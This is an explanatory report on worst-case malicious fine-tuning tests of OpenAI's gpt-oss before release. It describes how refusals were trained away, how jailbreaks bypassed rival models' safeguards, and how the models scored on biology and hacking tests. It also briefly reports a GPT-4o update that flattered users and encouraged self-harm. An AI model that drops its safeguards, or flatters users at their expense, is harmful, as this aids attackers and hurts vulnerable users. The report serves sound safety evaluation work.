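# Worst-Case Fine-Tuning Tests Before the Release of Open-Weight AI Models

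## Why testing the released version of an open model is not enough

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have all published such models. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and computer hacking, and the company used the results in deciding whether to publish. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. MFT gives the developer a worst-case estimate of what its model could do after a capable attacker had altered it.

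Testing the released version of an open model is not enough because anyone who downloads the model can change it. A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts using a vast amount of text. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the release, they take up 60.8 GiB, small enough for a memory stick, and the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" because most releases leave out the training data and training code. The omission matters little to an attacker, because the weights are enough to run the model and train it further.

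### What a developer gives up

Users of a hosted model send text to the developer's computers and get text back, but never hold the model file. The developer can therefore check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and filter what goes in or comes out. It can also withdraw an update and restore the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one.

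Monitoring has also caught malicious use of models. In a comment to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with the company.

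Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses most of its control over the model. It can take down the download page or release a corrected version, but existing copies will still work, and their users may not switch. Casper and colleagues put monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million. The developer can also ship filters with the model, but users can choose not to run them. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot make an open model closed again.

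Developers don't fully control hosted models either. Users trick these models into answering harmful requests with prompts known as jailbreaks, and some have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that hosting companies sell. The loss of control is also a good part of what makes open weights useful, because researchers can study the model's internals and an organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own premises. Still, the developer of a hosted model has a chance to discover a mistake and correct it, while only tests done before the upload can change the outcome for an open model.

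### What a refusal rate measures

Developers make a model safe for the public mostly through refusal training. After the main training, they train it further, partly on harmful requests, so that it declines to help. They then send it new harmful requests and measure how often it refuses (the refusal rate) or how often its output follows their rules. On OpenAI's standard tests of rule-following, gpt-oss-120b scored between 96.7 and 100 per cent, depending on the category. On a newer and harder set with longer conversations, it scored between 69 and 97 per cent.

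Those figures describe the model as OpenAI released it. But its refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, so anyone who has those weights can train it to stop refusing. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the scientific evidence, cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed techniques meant to resist this kind of retraining. Tse and colleagues note that attackers may not need to collect the examples themselves, since they can prompt the safeguarded model to write them. Researchers have built defences that last longer, in some cases through thousands of steps of further training, but Casper and colleagues note that an attack on that scale may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They count thousands of open text models that have already been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

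Suppose a model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and would get 60 questions right on a 100-question test about making a dangerous pathogen if it answered them all. Its score is roughly the share of questions it answers multiplied by the share of its answers that are right, so the released version scores 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.6 per cent. If someone retrains it to stop refusing, it scores 1.00 × 0.60, or 60 per cent, without having learned any more biology. A much weaker model with the same refusal training, which would get only 5 questions right if it answered them all, scores 0.05 per cent as released. Both released versions score well under one per cent, so a tester who saw only those versions would not know which model to worry about.

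*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes malicious fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss. The released model scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the approximate human-expert baseline of 20 per cent.

How much refusals hide depends on the test, though. Most of the biology tests in the paper ask innocent-looking laboratory questions, which the released model seldom refused, and it never refused on the hacking tests. Removing refusals changes little on tests like these because the released version already shows most of what it can do. Refusals hide the most when questions are openly about harm, and those are also the questions people most want answered before a release.

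A refusal rate helps predict how a model will behave for the majority of people, who will run it unmodified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and places the concern with highly motivated malicious actors. But the need for skill offers less protection than it seems to, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for anyone to download. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between guarded and unguarded versions widens as models get larger. If that holds, a model's refusal rate will become a poorer guide to its risk with each generation.

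### Willingness and skill

In the invented example, the attacker changed only whether the model answered. With more effort, an attacker can also improve the answers. Wallace and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and the distinction matters for nearly every later argument about gpt-oss.

Willingness is the easier of the two to change. OpenAI changed it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training strengthens the higher-scoring behaviour. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. This produced a helpful-only version, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. Wallace and colleagues report that refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its performance on a general science test.

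To raise a model's skill, an attacker has to teach it something new or train it to use what it has learned more effectively. That means collecting good material in the dangerous field, perhaps training the model to use a web browser or a terminal, and paying for the computing. Someone who means no harm may also make a model more dangerous by training it to be better at ordinary biology or at defending networks.

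The defences also differ. Refusal training does not reduce a model's skill, whereas filtering hazardous material out of the original training data leaves the model with less to reveal once its refusals are gone. Tse and colleagues regard such filtering as one of the most durable protections, but note that a user can supply the missing information through a document or a web search. Testing only a helpful-only version therefore shows a developer what is already in the weights, but not what an attacker with more resources could add.

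Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through training, tools, prompts or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation produces reassuring results because it underestimates what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for tests that approximate the full capability an adversary could extract. The tests should use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, along with the best available supporting software, and should include fine-tuning "if the weights will be released".

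### Dangerous compared with what

A model's score on a hazard test matters less than its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model could answer every question on a test and still give little uplift to an expert who already knew the answers, or to a beginner who could have found them in a library.

Testers can also compare the model with other models. A model's absolute risk is the danger it poses regardless of what else is available, while the marginal risk of releasing it is the danger the release adds to that of existing models and tools. If the stripped model from the example scores 60 and another free model, also stripped, scores 58, the marginal risk of publishing is probably small, even if a score of 60 is alarming in itself.

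There is a good argument for judging a model by the risk it adds to that of models already available. If attackers can already download something nearly as capable, withholding one more model protects almost nobody and deprives everyone who would have put it to good use. But small increases can add up, as people who use this argument admit. If ten releases in a row each raise capability by two points, each can pass as a marginal change, yet the public ends up with a model twenty points more capable than the one it started with. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up, as do Wallace and colleagues, who therefore want developers of open models to consider absolute risk too.

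OpenAI's absolute standard is its High threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* defines High as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. In cybersecurity, it is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework also has a higher level, Critical. These definitions come from the framework's second version, dated April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

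The biology definition of High measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold stays the same even though the many capable open models released since then can shrink the marginal risk of the next one. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones, but OpenAI must judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Test scores are only indicators of whether a model is High, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs them along with the rest of the evidence.

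Before OpenAI deploys a hosted model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework's examples of safeguards against malicious users are monitoring, restricting access to people the company trusts, and refusals that withstand jailbreaks. When the weights are downloadable, users can remove the refusals, and OpenAI can't monitor users or choose who they are. So for an open model, whether it is rated High nearly determines whether OpenAI can release it under its own policy.

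### What developers reported before August 2025

Wallace and colleagues write that developers of earlier open models estimated possible harms by reporting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. They cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. They think such tests give a useful signal but cover only the released version of a model.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes uplift studies, which test whether a model helps people do harmful tasks. One measured how much a virtual assistant improved the results of novice and expert hackers on simulated challenges, and another tested whether Llama 3 could make people better at planning chemical or biological attacks. Such studies come much closer to measuring real harm than a count of refusals does. They still differ from a retraining test because they measure what people achieve with the version they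 are given, and someone else may later make a more capable one.

In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, "including by finetuning". Very few developers seem to have published such tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found tests of tampering reported only for gpt-oss. They caution that where there is "no mention" of such tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer ran any.

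### An estimate and a decision

A worst-case estimate is meant to answer two questions that testing the released version cannot: how much harm the model could help a capable attacker do once they have modified it, and how much of that harm they could do with what they can already download. Wallace and colleagues say they aim to find the ceiling for misuse. The *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because methods keep improving after the test. That seems the right way to read results for weights that stay in circulation for years.

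A developer can publish such an estimate without committing to act on it. Publication is still useful because outsiders can criticise the method and other developers can copy it, but it doesn't show what result, if any, would have stopped the release. For the estimate to determine whether a model is released, someone has to set a threshold beforehand, and whoever has the final say has to respect it. Tse and colleagues propose a scheme in which the developer releases a model in full if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, releases a riskier model in stages or to vetted users, and withholds a model that crosses a red line until it has been evaluated again.

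OpenAI's practice falls somewhere between the two. The High threshold existed months before gpt-oss came out, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the MFT results and concluded that the model had not reached that threshold. But the group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", and that their paper does not aim to make a final determination of the risk.

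## OpenAI's gpt-oss test: the assumed attacker and the biology experiments

The model that someone produces by fine-tuning gpt-oss can depend heavily on their resources, so Wallace and colleagues had to decide which attacker to imitate. They chose one near the top of the range. This attacker has technical expertise, an understanding of machine learning, and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and can collect training data in the dangerous field and spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

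Excluding attackers who could train such a model from scratch is sensible, because they would gain little by downloading one. But the computing cost of one successful training run does not separate them from the assumed attacker. OpenAI reports in the model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is itself a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker more likely lacks the trillions of words of prepared text, the money for all the runs that fail, and people who have trained such a model before.

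To simulate an attacker, the researchers used the RL training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Few outsiders have anything as good, which is probably the best reason to take the results seriously. But in biology the researchers relied mainly on one approach, further RL on a nearly finished model, and they describe their training data as relatively small and their tools as basic.

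The assumed attacker does not cover everyone who might make gpt-oss more dangerous. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up means no harm and may spend far more than the assumed attacker could. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider anyone with more resources than this attacker.

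The assumed attacker is also much more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, who could not have run this experiment. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, and they think this helps them estimate an upper bound on the danger from novices. That reasoning is fair for a novice working alone. But a novice can also download a model that a skilled team has already modified, so an expert attacker is the right one to imitate even if the concern is novices.

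### What the researchers wanted to know

Wallace and colleagues ask how capable gpt-oss is compared with existing models, and whether it advances the frontier in biology and hacking. They also ask how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily someone could do the same once the weights were public.

The experiments provide much better evidence about the scores an attacker could reach than about how easily an attacker could reach them. The researchers removed refusals with only light adjustment of the training settings, which suggests that many people could do this step. The difficulty of the biology training is harder to judge. It relied partly on OpenAI's private datasets, and an attacker would have to find or make substitutes. The experiments weren't designed to measure how long that would take or how much worse the substitutes would be.

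The researchers chose one closed model and three open ones for comparison. The closed model was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already rated below High. They used a helpful-only version to approximate what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The researchers also compared the models with human experts where possible.

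### Training the biology version

The researchers first retrained gpt-oss into a helpful-only version, whose refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent. OpenAI had used the same process on other models, including ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that can carry out tasks on the web. Such retraining can make a model less capable as well as more compliant, which would make it useless for estimating the worst case. Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ruled this out.

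The researchers then tried to make the model better at biology. This run also started from the nearly finished gpt-oss and included the anti-refusal data, so it produced a single model that would not refuse and, they hoped, was more skilled. During training, the model could search the web and read pages while it reasoned. The released gpt-oss can already use a browser, but the researchers wanted this model to browse better because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improves results on biological-risk tests.

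The biology data combined public datasets with private ones, some of which were made with outside experts. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers added training data aimed at that weakness. A weakness that remains after targeted training is better evidence of a model's limits than a weakness nobody has tried to fix.

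### Four tests and their human baselines

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can correct laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote the original as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, which are harder because the model can't pick from a list. Each question is based on a common published protocol with a serious error added. It describes the result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. Wallace and colleagues use a baseline of 54 per cent, which they describe as the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. In the model card, OpenAI calls this figure a consensus baseline and gives 42 per cent as the median expert's score.

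A model trained on a published protocol, or able to look it up, may identify the error without understanding the experiment. OpenAI blocked certain websites during the tests and reviewed suspicious browsing by hand. It also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from material that isn't online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory, then wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake in one step and its result. Quality checks left 52 protocols. Twelve PhD experts answered one question on each, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The baseline is again the experts' 80th-percentile score, which here is only 36.4 per cent.

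Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting (Tacit Knowledge) is a multiple-choice test of things people learn by doing the work or by knowing others who do it. OpenAI made it with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. OpenAI calculated the test's 80 per cent baseline by marking the answer that the most experts had chosen for each question. Individual experts did worse, with the 80th percentile at 63 per cent. A model that scores 70 per cent has therefore beaten most individual experts but is still below the baseline.

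Gryphon Free Response, from the same partnership, is a set of long-form questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the agent's release. The released model scored 0.0 on it because it refused to answer. Another language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked the marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement. The expert baseline is about 20 per cent.

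All four tests measure how well a model answers questions rather than uplift, and no novices took part in the experiments. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might get stuck.

### What the training changed

The percentage scores below come from Wallace and colleagues, who tested a copy of gpt-oss saved shortly before training ended. For the model card, OpenAI tested the version it released, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. The three competing open models had no web browser.

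| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, helpful-only | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, helpful-only, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, helpful-only, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
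| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals raised the Gryphon Free Response score from 0.0 to 62.5, the only large change. It made little difference on the other tests, apart from a four-point fall on ProtocolQA that amounts to about four questions. Adding browsing then raised the Tacit Knowledge score by 8.4 points and the other scores by less. The biology training, which took the most specialised data, added a further 0.3 to 4.6 points. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser.

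The small effect of the biology training has two possible explanations, and the scores fit both. gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of RL, and the researchers expected only targeted gains from more, so there may have been little left to gain. Or the extra training may have been too small to teach the model much that was new. Only the first explanation gives reason to think that an attacker with a bigger budget would also gain little.

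The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three tests and roughly the same on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that it was one point ahead on Tacit Knowledge, but their table shows it about one point behind, and OpenAI's model card also puts o3 ahead. The gap was widest on ProtocolQA, at 11 points. The extra data was meant to fix this weakness, but after the training gpt-oss still scored only about half of the 54 per cent baseline and well below the median expert.

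The argument that gpt-oss is not too dangerous because it falls short of experts rests on the two protocol tests. On Gryphon Free Response, every model in the table scores more than three times the expert baseline when it answers, so that test can't support the claim. On Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss beats most individual experts and narrowly misses their pooled score. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. The reviewers disagreed about how much to rely on it.

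TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so small differences in score mean little. Each question is worth 1.9 points, and the gain from malicious fine-tuning, from 23.0 to 25.7, is less than a question and a half. If the questions are treated as a sample of all those the experts might have written, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way for a model that gets a quarter of them right. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model answered the same questions, and Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss's lead over the open rivals on this test is statistically significant. The gap between the models and the human baseline is harder to estimate because it also depends on which 12 experts took the test.

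### Asking many times and taking a vote

An attacker can also use more computing power on each question after training. Wallace and colleagues tried a method they call consensus, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times independently and its most common answer is taken as final. This did not improve performance.

Majority voting can correct a model's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right one of two options on each attempt, the majority of 33 attempts will be right about 99 per cent of the time. If it instead always gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right and the other 30 wrong, voting leaves its score at 70. The flat result for gpt-oss looks more like the second case. On many of the questions it missed, the model probably lacked the relevant knowledge or repeated the same error each time.

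Later work on a related method is consistent with this. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) let 14 reasoning models reason for longer on two tests of factual knowledge, and accuracy did not consistently improve. Longer reasoning is a different technique from voting, but both use more computation without giving the model facts it never learned.

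Extra computing could still help an attacker in biology despite this result. Voting works only where there is a short list of answers to count, and someone planning an experiment has no such list. They could instead ask for several plans and have an expert, or another model, pick the best. Wallace and colleagues mention selection by a second model among the methods that might have raised their scores.

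### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, reusing a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

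To see whether halving the biology data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved and which performs about as well on general tests of science and mathematics. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture they had used on gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models were about as close on biology as they were on everything else.

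Wallace and colleagues caution developers that filtering brought no easy gains. They also suggest, more hopefully, that if halving the data did so little harm to the model's performance in biology, an attacker may not gain much by training it on more biology text. That second inference needs more care. A fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty after a random half is removed, and a large model may learn it just as well. But an attacker who restored knowledge that OpenAI had removed completely would be teaching the model something it had never seen. The researchers acknowledge, as a limit of their study, that putting back the documents removed by the CBRN filter might raise capabilities further than RL did.

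The comparison also involves only one pair of models, which may differ in many ways besides the amount of biology they read. A cleaner experiment trains otherwise similar models with and without certain material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, did this with text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored low on proxy tests for biological threats, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). So removing material before training can make a lasting difference, although OpenAI's milder treatment, which left half of the material in place, had no visible effect.

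### The rivals had not had the same treatment

The largest problem with the comparison is that only gpt-oss underwent malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival this way, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimate the other open models' worst-case capabilities. They bypassed the rivals' refusals by using jailbreak prompts and by sampling repeatedly and discarding any refusals, but they didn't train those models to browse or give them extra biology training.

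OpenAI compared gpt-oss's score after malicious fine-tuning with the best rival's score as downloaded, which tends to overstate what gpt-oss adds to the worst case. The real addition is gpt-oss's lead over the score an attacker could reach by giving that rival the same fine-tuning. An attacker can always keep the original rival if the retraining goes badly, so that score can't be lower than the rival's score as downloaded. The measured difference is therefore at least as large as the real one.

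The table gives some idea of the size of the effect. The fairest comparison with the other three open models uses the helpful-only gpt-oss without a browser. That version came last of the four on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, second on ProtocolQA, and first on TroubleshootingBench. With browsing and biology training, gpt-oss led on every test except Gryphon Free Response. Most of its apparent lead therefore came from browsing and training that the other models did not get.

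Those two steps raised gpt-oss's score by 8.7 points on Tacit Knowledge, 9.0 on Gryphon Free Response, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. If each rival had gained the same number of points on each test, Kimi K2 would reach 83.3 on Tacit Knowledge, against 75.7 for gpt-oss. Qwen3 Thinking would reach 85.8 on Gryphon Free Response, and DeepSeek R1-0528 would narrowly lead on ProtocolQA with 29.5. TroubleshootingBench would be the only test where gpt-oss still led, by about five points.

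Nobody knows whether the rivals would have gained that much, but some evidence suggests they would have gained something. Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing added, and it outscored plain R1 on all four tests they ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found that dangerous capabilities in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families rose substantially once safeguards were removed. This second finding is more limited support, because OpenAI's jailbreaks had already bypassed some of the rivals' safeguards.

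An error in this direction is the safer one for a developer that wants to claim its release adds little. Wallace and colleagues note that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still beat it is probably more capable. But an attacker would care about more than scores. Models also differ in how easy they are to retrain, how much they cost to run and how often they make things up, and the researchers list such factors among those they did not measure. For example, gpt-oss runs on a single graphics card. An attacker who could run it might be unable to run a slightly better rival that needs many cards, and in that case gpt-oss would add more than the scores suggest.

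How much gpt-oss added to existing open models also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open rival when the work began, and the other two came out partway through. In the model card, OpenAI writes that these two newer models had improved enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. That fits the Tacit Knowledge scores, where Kimi K2 cut the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead from 7.0 points to 1.1. The newer models did not change the lead on the two protocol tests, because DeepSeek's model still scored highest of the three rivals. The clearest exception to the claim that gpt-oss added little is its 7.3-point lead on TroubleshootingBench, the test whose protocols no model could have found online.

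### Why the comparison leaves absolute risk open

The rival models were not fine-tuned, so their scores may understate the risk that already existed. If Kimi K2 would score 83 on Tacit Knowledge after the same fine-tuning, then anyone could already download a model and train it to beat the pooled answers of PhD experts on that test. Releasing gpt-oss would then add less risk than the uncorrected comparison suggests, which counts in favour of release. But the absolute risk would be higher than it had seemed, and gpt-oss would be no less capable of helping someone do harm.

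The comparisons with experts and with o3 bear on absolute risk. The argument from o3 is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores no higher overall than a model OpenAI had already placed below High, so gpt-oss should be below High too. This is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly and on o3 being some distance below the threshold. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for deciding when a model crosses it. OpenAI could have learned much more about what gpt-oss added by fine-tuning all three open rivals, but that would not have shown how near o3 was to High.

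## OpenAI's gpt-oss test: the cybersecurity experiments and the release decision

In the hacking experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, but it had judged its most capable released models to be well below High in cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 therefore provides evidence about absolute risk, as it did in biology, but almost none about marginal risk, because the researchers did not run the same tests on open rivals such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2.

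The researchers expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to run more operations than their staff could carry out by hand. Such a group needs a model that can carry out much of an attack itself, not just help a programmer write code, so the tests gave the model a computer and a goal and left it to work out the steps.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

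A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a puzzle from a hacking competition. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, a website or an encryption scheme. A contestant who exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof. OpenAI took public challenges from several competitions, and its in-house expert sorted most of them by whether they needed high-school, collegiate or professional skills. According to OpenAI's model card, every collegiate and professional challenge requires at least two linked steps, and nobody can solve one by copying a textbook example.

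A cyber range is an emulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole operation. OpenAI used five. The hardest, which it rated as medium difficulty, imitates an online shop. The model has to break into the database through the website, reuse leaked passwords and move from one machine to another. In the four easier ranges it has to:

- gain higher privileges on a small network
- set up remote control of an isolated machine
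- steal cloud credentials through a badly written web server
- string together several simple weaknesses in order to tamper with shared content

Even the hardest range is simpler than a real company's network. Wallace and colleagues therefore reason that a model that does well might still fall short of High, but one that does badly probably lacks skills it would need to attack real systems on its own. They collected no human scores for comparison, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTF challenges.

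### Training the hacking version

The researchers again used RL, this time on 264 CTF challenges from the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets. The model worked in a Linux terminal with common hacking tools installed, where it reasoned, typed commands, read the output and tried again. The researchers kept the professional challenges for the final test. They also held out Cybench, a public collection of CTF challenges, to decide when to stop training, since a model trained too long on a few hundred challenges can start to memorise them instead of getting better at hacking.

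The model could also browse the web, so it could have cheated by looking up solutions, which contestants often publish after a competition. The researchers had o3 search for every website that carried solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search several times, and blocked the sites it found. They also blocked any page containing the flag or the name of the challenge, apart from a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser.

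Blocking websites does not stop the model from using solutions it may have read during pre-training. The CTF challenges were all public, unlike the protocols in TroubleshootingBench. But any memorised solutions would raise the model's score, so this flaw is unlikely to have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

### The scores

The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI says the hacking version scored 3 percentage points below o3 and describes the two as comparable. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. OpenAI did not report the hacking version's scores on the high-school and collegiate challenges because it had trained the model on them.

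Every model scored 0 per cent on the ranges when working without help. OpenAI reports 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 attempts at each range, a model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent on that range, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Across all five ranges, there would be 150 failures, which imply an average success rate of no more than about 2 per cent. The zeros are good evidence that gpt-oss could not reliably run an operation alone. They don't help in judging the training's effect, because a model could improve a good deal and still fail every range.

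OpenAI also ran the ranges while giving the model either a rough plan or part of the code needed for a solution. The two published accounts give different results for the rough plans. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI says in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints. The two accounts cover tests of slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain some of the difference.

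The disagreement doesn't affect the High rating much, because that rating is mainly about automating whole operations. It matters more for the attacker OpenAI imitated, who has technical expertise and might well supply a rough plan. If hints were enough for gpt-oss to complete a range, it could save such a person work but not replace them.

### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser, which had helped most in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss already did not refuse the hacking tests. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases, as classified by another model. Browsing found useful information only 4 per cent of the time.

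Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor general skill at long tasks. The model mishandled the time limits on its tools and ran commands that took too long. It abandoned promising approaches too early, and sometimes stopped working on the problem and guessed the flag. It also formatted tool commands incorrectly and failed to use helpful hints. Since gpt-oss already had extensive training in this kind of work, the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

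That explanation fits the results, and it suggests that an attacker would gain little by collecting more puzzles of the same kind. But it also means that some of the obstacles were unrelated to hacking, so someone with no interest in security could make gpt-oss better at hacking by building better software for keeping any AI agent on track.

The researchers tried two other ways to raise the scores. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, both in the original wording and as reworded by gpt-oss, but neither version helped. In the second method, gpt-oss proposed several commands at each step and chose the best, which produced minor gains. Neither method raised the score by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

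### How many attempts would an attacker need?

An attacker can also let the model try the same challenge repeatedly. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10 per cent chance per attempt then has a 72 per cent chance of solving the challenge at least once in 12 attempts.

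The CTF scores already allow for many repeated attempts. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. By the usual calculation, a challenge the model solved in only one of the 16 runs counts as 75 per cent solved, because a random selection of 12 runs has a 75 per cent chance of including the successful one.

Wallace and colleagues then estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75 per cent on the professional set, a target they seem to have chosen as an example. They could not assume that attempts were independent, since a model that misunderstands a puzzle once will often misunderstand it again. Their formula adds a second number, α, to account for this:

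pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. When α is below 1, each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted the curve to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts.

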